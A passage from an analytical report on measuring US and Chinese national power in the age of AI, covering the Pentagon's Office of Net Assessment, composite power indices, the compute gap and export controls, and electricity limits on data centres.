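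Marshall thought that even the new figure was too low. The CIA's estimate left out much of the state's spending to prepare industry for war and support allies abroad. At one point the CIA and the Pentagon estimated that bunkers for the leadership alone took 1–2% of output. Marshall also suspected that the agency was overestimating the size of the economy. Together, these errors would make the defence burden look smaller than it was. For example, if the estimates were 15 for defence and 100 for GNP, the burden would appear to be 15%, but if defence really cost 19 and GNP was only 80, it would be about 24%.

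| Estimate | Share of Soviet GNP |
|---|---|
| CIA, before the 1976 revision | 6–8% |
| CIA, after the revision | 11–13% |
| CIA, 1980s | 15–17% |
| Marshall, late 1980s, with wider costs | 20–30% |

Soviet disclosures did not settle the argument. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a defence budget of 77 billion roubles, almost four times the previously published figure but still under a tenth of GNP. The next year he put it at 18% of national income, a narrower measure of output. Because the state set the prices of weapons, no rouble figure could show exactly what they had cost the economy. The CIA's later figure seems reasonable for the armed forces themselves. Marshall's range is better read as the cost of the whole competition, and its upper end depends on what is included. He was right about the direction of the CIA's error, since each of the agency's main revisions raised its estimate.

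The estimate changed what the same forces implied. Marshall took the doubled figure to mean that the Soviet Union was straining to keep up and could not do so indefinitely, while some people in Washington took it as proof of a huge build-up. His reading suggested a strategy of making the competition more expensive. The Soviets were devoted to air defence and had an enormous border to protect. If the United States kept building long-range bombers, Moscow would probably keep buying missiles to shoot them down, even though American ballistic missiles could destroy the country anyway.

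The strategy's effect is harder to establish. Marshall himself had noted in 1966 that the Soviet emphasis on air defence dated from Stalin's time, so much of the spending would have happened anyway. CIA analysts later concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown after the mid-1970s, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that American programmes were driving them up. The strategy was also dangerous where it played on Soviet fears of a surprise attack. The evidence for Marshall's diagnosis is stronger than the evidence that his office helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union.

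### From a Soviet worry to four elements

The office's best-known idea began with the rival's view of the balance. In the 1980s Soviet theorists wrote about a "military-technical revolution". They feared American systems that combined surveillance with precision weapons, according to an essay from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Soviet plans for a war in Europe relied on superior numbers and successive waves of troops. If the Americans could find and hit the later waves before they reached the front, the plans would fail.

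Marshall took the worry seriously and asked a member of his staff, the army officer Andrew Krepinevich, to examine it. Krepinevich's assessment of 1992 looked back at earlier upheavals in warfare and concluded that a new one was under way but still at an early stage. The office came to prefer the term *revolution in military affairs* for such changes. Krepinevich identified four elements, which German armoured warfare illustrates well:

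1. Technological change. Engines and radios became reliable enough for the battlefield.
2. New military systems. Armies built tanks that could travel long distances and talk to each other.
3. Operational innovation. German commanders used them to break through and drive deep, instead of supporting infantry along the whole front.
4. Organisational adaptation. The army put tanks in divisions of their own, so that they did not have to move at walking pace.

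France had at least as many tanks as Germany in 1940, and many of them had thicker armour and better guns. But most lacked radios, and French commanders spread a large share of them along the front to support infantry. Marshall argued that technology makes a military revolution possible, but that one happens only when militaries develop new ways of operating, often with new organisations to carry them out.

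The 1991 Gulf War made the idea famous, but it also led many officers to conclude that precision strike was *the* revolution, when the office had meant it as one in a series.

CSET later applied the four elements to AI in the American and Chinese armed forces. It found that technological change was fast but uneven, and that new systems in areas such as logistics, cyber operations and drones were mostly immature. It saw almost no operational innovation, since American plans still relied on long-range fire and manoeuvre with some help from AI. Chinese strategists had begun to write about "intelligentised" warfare, which is aimed partly at the enemy's perceptions and decisions. Neither country had reorganised its forces around AI. CSET concluded that AI was unlikely to transform warfare soon.

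The technical half of that verdict is out of date. CSET was describing systems that often failed outside the conditions they were trained in, and AI has improved enormously since. CSET's point about organisation does not depend on model quality, because an army can buy a far better model and still use it to write the same orders for the same units.

One of CSET's historical examples is less convincing. CSET argues that the American and Japanese navies both had advanced aircraft carriers before the Second World War, and that the United States gained a decisive advantage from better ways of using them. But Japan's use of six carriers as one force to attack Pearl Harbor was also a major innovation, and American shipyards later outbuilt Japan's many times over. The four elements are good for checking whether a revolution has occurred, but not for predicting who will gain from it, especially if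 both sides have all four.

### New terms, new weights, new goals

The office ran a summer study on AI as early as 2016, and Daniels and Chang (2021) say in *National Power After AI* that their framework benefited directly from it. They compare a major innovation to a change in climate, which makes some of a state's old characteristics more useful and others less so. They object to picturing AI as a race in which each side makes its existing forces, say, 10% faster.

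Power, in a rough formula, is a sum of elements xᵢ with weights wᵢ:

P = Σ wᵢxᵢ

An innovation can add a new element to the sum, as the internal combustion engine added oil. It can change the weight of an existing one, as navies and ballistic missiles did by making distance a poorer defence. It can also change what states are trying to achieve, and therefore what P should measure. Before industrialisation, conquering land was one of the main ways for a state to become richer, but afterwards a state could also grow by raising productivity, so conquest became less attractive. Daniels and Chang do not think anyone can write down such a formula for all states and times, but distinguishing the three effects is still useful.

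For AI, they list data, skilled researchers, computing power and well-adapted organisations as new elements. They emphasise organisations because sensors and chips are of little use to an army that cannot label, combine and protect its data. For example, an enemy could "poison" the data to change what a system learns. Bureaucracies may also resist change. The US Air Force preferred crewed bombers to intercontinental missiles until President Eisenhower intervened, and many European monarchies refused to copy Napoleon's mass armies because these threatened the social order.

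Among the old elements, they expect population to matter less as machines take over routine mental work and some of the fighting. They expect scientists and engineers to matter more because AI makes each of them more productive. The second prediction holds only while AI complements human researchers. If AI can do most of the research itself, a country's supply of scientists will matter less and its computing power will matter more. AI could therefore make an element more important for some years and then less important.

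Their most worrying examples concern how AI could change rivals' goals. In East Germany, more than 1.5% of the population worked for the secret police as employees or informers. At that rate, a country of 1.4 billion would need 21 million people to do the same work. If software can do most of it, more governments may find it affordable to rule by surveillance. If AI made propaganda much more effective, China might decide that persuasion was a better way to gain Taiwan than invasion, and an assessment that compared landing craft would then measure the wrong contest.

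### Why composite scores mislead

Many analysts would still like a single number. The most widely used is the Composite Index of National Capability, which the political scientist J. David Singer and colleagues developed for the Correlates of War project, a large collection of data on wars and states. For each country it takes the average of six shares of the world total:

CINC = (population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military spending + military personnel) / 6

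A country with a tenth of the world's total on every measure would score 0.1. The index is useful for statistical studies of hundreds of states over two centuries, because the data exist and the rule is always the same. But it can be badly wrong about a particular rivalry. It put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States for much of the 1970s and 1980s. In 2007 it gave China 0.199 and the United States 0.142, although American forces were far more capable at the time.

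The formula measures size but not efficiency. Two of its six terms count people, none measures technology, and higher military spending always raises the score. Using the CIA's revised 1976 rouble figures for Soviet military spending in such an index would have made the Soviet Union look stronger, even though the agency had just discovered that Soviet factories were less efficient than it had thought.

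AI scorecards have the same problem, plus a wider choice of ingredients. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which ranked the United States first and China second in 2025, lets users set the weights themselves. The effect is easy to see with four measures from Stanford's AI Index of the same year:

| Measure | United States | China | US share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 73% |
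| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | 92% |
| Share of the world's AI patents, 2023 | 14.2% | 69.7% | 17% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2023 | 37,600 | 276,300 | 12% |

If models, investment, patents and robots get equal weight, China leads by 52 to 48. If models and investment get 30% each, and patents and robots 20% each, the United States leads by 55 to 45. The data are the same in both cases, so which country leads depends on whether the user thinks models and investment matter slightly more than patents and robots.

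Even with better weights, adding up scores assumes that a surplus of one input can always make up for a shortage of another, which the first section showed is false for many inputs. A country with more chips than it could power would get full credit for the idle ones, and the total would not show that electricity was the limit. In *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age*, a RAND team led by Tellis (2000) proposed looking separately at a state's resources, how well it turns them into something useful, and the military capability that results. This approach produces a longer report and no ranking, but it shows which stage is holding a state back.

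Daniels and Chang quote one of Marshall's favourite reminders, that in 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its GNP, yet built a navy that could challenge the American one. A composite score of national power would have correctly predicted who would win a long war, but given little indication of the threat Japan's navy posed in the Pacific in 1941.

### Can anyone check the results?

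Net assessment replaces the formula with expert judgement, which also has drawbacks. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes the Pentagon's net assessment office as often secretive and sometimes opaque. Its main products were classified, so outsiders could seldom compare its predictions with what happened. Defenders reply that an honest comparison needs secret information about both sides, and that a frank list of American weaknesses would help an enemy. These reasons justify secrecy at the time but not decades later, when someone could publish the old judgements and count the mistakes.

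Krepinevich answered the critics in an essay published by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. He argued that the office had foreseen several decades ahead that great-power competition would return and that China would become a military challenger. This is impressive, but Krepinevich used to work for the office and picked this success from fifty years of its work. Marshall himself thought forecasts become unreliable after about five years, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting the office with thirty years of foresight.

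Critics have also accused the office of exaggerating threats, first from the Soviet Union and then from China. An office that looks for future dangers has an incentive to find them. The best counterexample is the study of the Soviet burden, which found that the Soviet Union was weaker than its number of tanks suggested, although others used the same figures to warn about the Soviet threat.

The complaint about waste had the most political force. Lubin (2025) reported that Republican Senator Chuck Grassley accused the office of wasting money, while Democratic Senator Jack Reed defended it. Krepinevich pointed out that the office had only a dozen or so staff and about $20 million a year for research. That budget is roughly one dollar in every 40,000 the Pentagon spends. Closing the office could therefore save very little, though its small budget does not excuse bad contracts.

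### What has become of the office

On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the Office of Net Assessment. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reports that his memo reassigned its civilian staff, returned its military staff to their services and cancelled its contracts. An official statement reprinted by Small Wars Journal (2025) promised a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's priorities. Officials had 30 days to produce the plan, according to Militarnyi's *Key Pentagon Think Tank Disbanded as U.S. Reviews Defense Priorities*.

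An analysis from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded that the reason was at least partly political. The day after the memo, a Pentagon account on X accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", the Trump administration's name for the investigation of the president's 2016 campaign.

In October 2025 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office with a lower status and a smaller budget. The Department of Defense's June 2026 list still has the director's post under former positions, with nobody listed after James Baker, who succeeded Marshall and left on the day of the memo. Both could be right if the new office no longer has a director who advises the secretary in person. Marshall had that access for four decades, and without it a good assessment may not reach anyone who can act on it.

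## Compute: how far more chips give a lasting lead

Chips are the easiest AI input to count. In November 2026 the China analyst Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, but that its best models are only six to nine months ahead. Either chips matter less than many governments believe, or they matter mainly for something other than the quality of the best model.

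### From the factory to the data centre

An AI chip consists of logic silicon, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data. Manufacturers join the two in a single package. A shortage of logic, memory or packaging can limit how many chips can be finished, so the *AI chip components documentation* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tracks each separately. A single Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026).

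Chips vary so much that analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. Stanford HAI put the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s and more than that entire stock. The computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

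At that rate, most of the world's computing power is always less than a year old. If the stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60% of it is new by the end of that year. A country's share of all chips therefore moves quickly towards its share of the newest ones, so a lead in chips lasts only if the leader keeps getting most of the new supply.

New chips also need a building, cooling and power. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled what a company would earn from the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. They assumed the owner pays for it out of profits, rents out each Nvidia GB200 chip at an initial $10 an hour, keeps the chips busy 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. Revenue is the same in every country. The model adds up twelve years of cash flow and a resale value, discounted at about 6% a year.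 The results average two cases. In one, the owner waits for a grid connection, and in the other, the owner starts with its own gas generators.

In this model an American data centre is worth about $10 billion. Opening it a year late costs $543 million, compared with $441 million for doubling the price of electricity and $338 million for losing typical state tax breaks. Going from approval to first operation takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The Emirates rank first and the United States second, but a further year's delay would drop the United States to fifth.

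The timelines involve a lot of judgement. Recorded projects in the United States averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 with a grid connection, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these figures to 18 and 30 because queues are lengthening. They are less confident in the figures for other countries. Revenue is even more uncertain, and it matters more than location, since 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%.

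The model is about profit, and its ten countries do not include China, so it cannot show who is winning the contest between the United States and China. It probably also understates how much delay harms a state. A year's delay reduces the value of a data centre by about 5%. But if a small country's whole building programme is delayed by a year while the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold, the country gets only about 40% of the share it would have had.

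### How large the two gaps are

Wang gave no source for the seven-to-one ratio, but it fits Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to estimate where chips have gone. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an older count of large computing clusters that gives China a bigger share. Counting compute by owner instead of location makes the gap much wider. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

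| What is counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Large clusters by location, 2025 | about 75% | 14% | 5 to 1 |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 14 to 1 |

Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty in comparing American and Chinese compute. Epoch AI estimated, mainly from indictments and press reports, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Replacing the median with the low and high estimates gives a total of 1.6 to 2.9 million, against about 12 million in the United States. Depending on smuggling alone, the United States could therefore have anywhere from four to nearly eight times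 as much compute as China. Chinese firms can also rent chips in foreign data centres, generally legally, and counts of the chips located in China leave those out.

The best-documented estimate of the gap between models comes from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested a leading Chinese model in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* adds that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed. The estimate fits Wang's range but cannot confirm his figure for November, because Chinese firms have since released stronger models.

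Other estimates give the performance gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found that it fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3% by October.

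A shrinking gap in test scores doesn't necessarily mean that China is catching up. Suppose the best American model scores 50 on a test, then 80, 92 and 97 at intervals of eight months, and the best Chinese model is always eight months behind. The gap falls from 30 points to 12 and then 5, only because scores near the top of a test have little room left to rise. CAISI's estimate in months avoids this problem, though it depends on which tests the agency chose and covers only models that companies have released.

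The gap also differs by task. Bloomberg Intelligence noted that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu had topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. But when American and British government testers tried Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, it did much worse than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks such as writing exploits, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Six to nine months is a fair estimate of the general lag in the spring of 2026, but it is a poor guide to the lag in any particular military skill.

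### What the chips are for

AI developers divide their computing among research, training and running models, the three uses that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) tries to measure. A lead in chips gives a different advantage in each use.

In research, laboratories use chips to run experiments. They test new methods on small models before risking an expensive training run, and with more chips they can test more methods, at larger scale. The knowledge they gain keeps its value for as long as rivals don't have it. Whether seven times the chips would bring close to seven times the progress depends on how easily computing can substitute for good researchers, the elasticity discussed in the first section.

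For training, the size of the largest sites matters more than the national total, because a big training run needs many chips working closely together. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A lead in training lasts only until a rival trains an equally good model.

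Running models turns chips into labour. The number of copies that a stock of chips can run at once is roughly

N = C × F × u / (2 × P × v)

where C is the number of chips, F is the operations each can do per second and u is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. P is the number of parameters (the model's internal settings) that the model uses for each token, or piece of a word, and v is the number of tokens each copy produces per second. The 2 is there because each parameter takes about two operations.

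Suppose an H100 can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second but reaches only a tenth of that because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, the chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, enough to run 20 copies at 50 tokens a second each. The United States has about 12.3 million H100-equivalents, calculated as 72% of Stanford HAI's total, and a tenth of them could run about 25 million copies. A tenth of China's 1.7 million could run 3.4 million. Since the copies never stop, those in the United States would work as many hours as about 100 million full-time employees, and those in China as many as about 14 million.

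These assumptions are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. A model that used five times as many parameters per token would cut the American number to 5 million. A country that uses larger models to lead in quality therefore gives up some of its lead in numbers.

H100-equivalents are also an imperfect unit here because running a model depends heavily on memory speed. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with American rules. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that an H20 may be better than an H100 at running models. However, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That suggests the newest chips, most of which go to the United States, are also better at running models than their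 rating implies, so the two errors at least partly cancel out when comparing the two countries.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, describe how such numbers could matter for defence. The three work at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. They imagine six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising codebreaking idea a year, at a cost of more than a million dollars. AI agents could produce and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. The agents' ideas can be far worse on average and still be better value, provided that checking each one costs little. Generous and colleagues think this condition holds for codebreaking, the design of shaped charges and the detection of submarines.

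Suppose one attempt in a billion succeeds and each copy makes one attempt a day. The United States, with 25 million copies, would wait an average of 40 days for a success, and China, with 3.4 million, would wait about ten months. More copies bring the result sooner but don't stop the other side from reaching it. The example also overstates the leader's advantage, because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, so the millionth attempt adds less than the first.

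### Why a large gap in chips produces a small gap in models

Because the world's stock of chips grows so fast, even a large ratio amounts to a fairly short delay. If one country has R times as much compute as another, and stocks grow g-fold each year, the follower has what the leader had

ln R / ln g

years earlier. Stanford HAI gives growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. With R = 7, the delay is 1.6 years, or about 20 months. Doubling the ratio to 14 would add only another seven months.

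That still leaves a year or so to explain. Part of the reason is that America's chips are not all used for its best models. Epoch AI found that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier laboratories, and in the United States several companies split the rest. A Chinese laboratory therefore competes against only one company's share of American chips. This may change, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the world's, and the top laboratories could have a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years.

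Chinese developers have also economised on computing. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts say American firms use plentiful chips to push performance as far as possible, while Chinese firms accept slightly worse performance in order to use much less computing. Followers can also learn from what leaders have already built, including by training on the outputs of their models.

The difference in chips shows more clearly in each country's AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese firms charge less and give many models away, so revenue exaggerates the difference in use. Even so, the tenfold revenue gap is much closer to the gap in chips than to an eight-month lag. A country with few chips can build a very good model and still be unable to run it for everyone who wants it.

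### Do export controls preserve the lead?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Supporters of the restrictions argue that China cannot make up the loss. According to an analysis from CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is worth about one H100-equivalent, so the sale would raise China's total from roughly 2 million H100-equivalents to 5 million. By the formula above, that would shorten its delay in compute by about nine months.

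Huawei's production figures support the argument. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, with the 2026 chips matching the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Huawei's 2026 output is a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips but less than 4% by computing power. CFR exaggerates when it says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of Huawei's computing power would be nearly four times what Nvidia is making this year.

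For now, memory limits Huawei. About 750,000 of this year's chips use a slower kind of memory that a Chinese firm can make in quantity, and 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The other 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied, and the stockpile is nearly gone. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing per gigabyte to grow from three-fold to nine-fold, for a combined advantage of about a hundredfold in 2028. By then, the weaker performance of each chip will be replacing memory as Huawei's main limit. Huawei's manufacturer can fit only half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's, and the controls keep it from buying the machines it would need to catch up.

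Critics reply that the controls give Huawei a protected market and Chinese engineers a strong reason to make its chips work. There are signs of this. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a cluster in Zhengzhou with 100,000 Chinese-made AI processors, which could meet 5–10% of China's demand for running models. Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

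Chinese chips can replace Western ones most easily for running models. If Huawei's best chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, though less than a third of the arithmetic. Replacing Western chips is harder for training, partly because of software. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

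Selling China more American chips is also unlikely to stop it from replacing them. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips anyway by restricting imports, and Wang reports that Beijing already limits purchases from Nvidia. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, eight years before the main American controls began. The controls have probably made Chinese firms try harder, but the production figures suggest that the restrictions on memory and machinery have reduced output more than the extra effort has raised it. Chinese firms can get around controls on finished chips more easily, by smuggling chips in or renting them abroad.

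### One year ahead and five

Over the next year, chips meet the first three conditions of the four-part test. They are the main limit on compute in China, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the country has more than enough land and power to run every chip it can plausibly make. Electricity is often the tighter limit in the United States, but China has fewer chips and is therefore the side that has to catch up. The two countries' stocks are very unequal, and China cannot close the gap within a year by making or smuggling chips. Only a change in American policy, or China renting far more chips abroad, could narrow it that quickly.

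It is much less certain that the United States could turn its lead in chips into a decisive advantage. Within a year, the lead would provide somewhat better models and several times as many copies of them. That should be worth a great deal commercially, and could bring some military discoveries months earlier. To be decisive, one of those discoveries would have to give the United States power over China before China made the same discovery.

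The inequality in compute will probably persist over the next five years, but forecasts of its size conflict. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's compute will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. Wang thinks the gap is widening, and current supply supports this. If China has 10% of the world's stock and gets 5% of new chips while the stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, its share falls to 7%. To reach 15%, China would need more than 15% of new supply for some time, which is unlikely without large imports, given Huawei's prospects to 2028.

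The same arithmetic could later favour China. If it somehow gained half of new supply, its share would jump from 10% to 34% in a year. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced chip-printing machines until after 2030, and Huawei's first AI chip to get round the problem by stacking layers of logic is due in 2030. Wang thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to American ones. China already has more electricity and more researchers than the United States, so Wang used to think that solving the chip shortage would put China in the better position, but now also sees its weak economy and the state's power over its AI companies as serious handicaps. A five-year American lead in chips is therefore likely, but it could end quickly.

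A war over Taiwan could end the growth that all these forecasts depend on. Nvidia would lose its main manufacturer. China would suffer too, and Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to a chip supply shock. Few new chips would reach anyone, so each country would have to rely on those it had already installed, and the American lead would last about as long as those chips kept working.

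## Energy: when electricity limits AI more than chips do

China has more electricity than its AI chips can use, while the United States is running short of sites with enough power for its chips. Morgan Stanley estimates that through 2028 American data-centre developers will have about a third less power than they would need to run the chips the bank expects manufacturers to sell (reported in Bryant 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*). Some of the best-known people in the industry think China's lead in electricity could decide the AI race. To judge whether they are right, we need to know how much computing a gigawatt provides and exactly what each country is short of.

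### How many chips a gigawatt can run

Chips draw less than half of the power that an AI data centre uses. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.53 for the other parts of the server, by 1.14 for switches and other equipment outside it, and by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses at peak load. If each GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual kind of AI chip) draws 1,200 watts, the site needs

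1,200 × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2,930 watts

for each one, so a gigawatt runs about 340,000 of them. This assumes that every chip works at full load at the same time and that the site keeps no power in reserve. If better cooling cut the last factor from 1.4 to 1.2, the same gigawatt would run about 400,000.

Each of these GPUs does roughly 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so a gigawatt of them does the work of about 850,000 H100s. Older chips do less with the same power. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW. Dividing Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents by 30 gives about 570,000 per gigawatt. A company that has money but lacks power can therefore get about 50% more computing from the same electricity by replacing its old chips.

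### Four meanings of "more electricity"

People who say that China has more electricity may mean that it generates more, has more to spare, connects new users faster or charges less.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Generation in 2025 | about 4.4 trillion kWh | 10.6 trillion kWh |
| Share used by data centres | 4.7% (2024) | 1.6% (2025) |
| Spare capacity | about 76 GW, if data centres cut back at peak times | ample, by visitors' accounts |
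| Connection: one long power line | over 15 years before work began | under 3 years to build |
| Price per kWh | 16 cents (average household) | 2 cents (solar, before delivery) |

The generation figures come from *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). They matter less than they seem to, because AI still uses so little of the electricity generated. Li quotes forecasts that in 2030 data centres will use about 6% of China's electricity and 11.8% of America's.

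New capacity is a better guide, but raw figures overstate how much power it supplies. According to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, China added 434 GW of wind and solar power in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) counts solar at a fifth of its rated capacity. At that rate, China's 2025 wind and solar additions would supply about 87 GW, nearly three times what all the world's AI chips needed.

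Grids have spare capacity because utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest. Epoch AI cites an estimate that American grids could take on 76 GW of data centres if the centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, through partial reductions spread over about 85 hours. No one has tried this at anywhere near that scale. For China, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Fortune (2025) quotes Rui Ma, founder of Tech Buzz China, who toured the country's AI hubs and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem". Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025), in *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, note that China wastes renewable power because its grid cannot carry it all to users.

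A data centre built beside the wind and solar farms can use some of that power. This is partly why the government has a programme, Eastern Data, Western Computing, to move computing work that can tolerate a delay to western provinces. *The Race to Power AI* (2026), a column in the state-run Beijing Review, says building and running a data centre there costs 50–70% as much as in the east. Even so, about 70% of the electricity for Chinese data centres still comes from coal.

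America's main weakness is connecting new power plants and large users to the grid. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains that grid operators have to simulate how each one would affect the grid at peak demand, then work out which lines and substations need upgrading. If an applicant drops out, the operator may have to repeat the studies for those behind it, and applicants have withdrawn 72% of requests since 2000. The median wait for a power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Kalra and colleagues compare a 1,287-mile Chinese transmission line, which took less than three years to build, with a 732-mile American one that took over 15 years to go from proposal to groundbreaking.

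The queues are a poor measure of the shortage. In August 2026 Texas had more than 474 GW of pending requests, about 90% of them tied to data centres, according to Fortune (2026). The highest demand its main grid had met by 2024 was 85.9 GW, so many of these projects are speculative. Li cites a forecast that American grid operators will serve about 28% of more than 1,000 GW of requests from data centres. That share, about 280 GW, would still be nearly three times what Epoch AI expects American AI to need in 2030.

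The prices in the table are not directly comparable, since a household's bill includes delivery. Xie (2026) gives the Chinese figure in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* and adds that sending the power east can easily double its cost. Wholesale prices in the American mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before. An independent monitor found that data centres caused up to a quarter of that increase, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

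### Turbines, transformers and neighbours

A company that doesn't want to wait for the grid can generate its own power, usually from gas, but it then has to wait for turbines.

| Equipment | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Large gas turbine from GE Vernova | delivery in 2031 for new reservations |
| Large gas turbine from Siemens Energy | about 3 years |
| Small gas turbine, from order to operation | 18–24 months |
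| Power transformer | 128 weeks |
| Transformer linking a power plant to the grid | 144 weeks |

GE Vernova's orders and reservations for gas turbines grew from 100 to 116 GW in one quarter (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). That is nearly six years of production at 20 GW a year. The company plans to reach 30 GW a year by 2030 if orders hold up (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). The transformer figures come from a 2025 survey reported by Power Magazine. By May 2026, pv magazine (2026) put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025) reports that the United States was importing 80% of its large transformers. Some come from China, which gives Beijing a little leverage over the American grid.

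A county that refuses permission for a 1 GW site limits supply as much as a factory that fails to deliver 1 GW of turbines. Li cites research finding that community resistance blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars' worth of American projects in 2025, a figure that has since passed $130 billion. In August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered an audit of every data-centre project seeking a grid connection, and developers must now disclose their water use, owners and effects on the community. Data centres then became an issue in the midterm elections.

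Generating power on site does not avoid this problem. The AI company xAI got its Memphis data centre running in 2024 by installing 422 MW of gas turbines when the grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW. Nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. In New Mexico, permit problems with a gas pipeline have led Oracle to issue a legal notice that could shield it from the cost of delays at a data centre it plans to rent.

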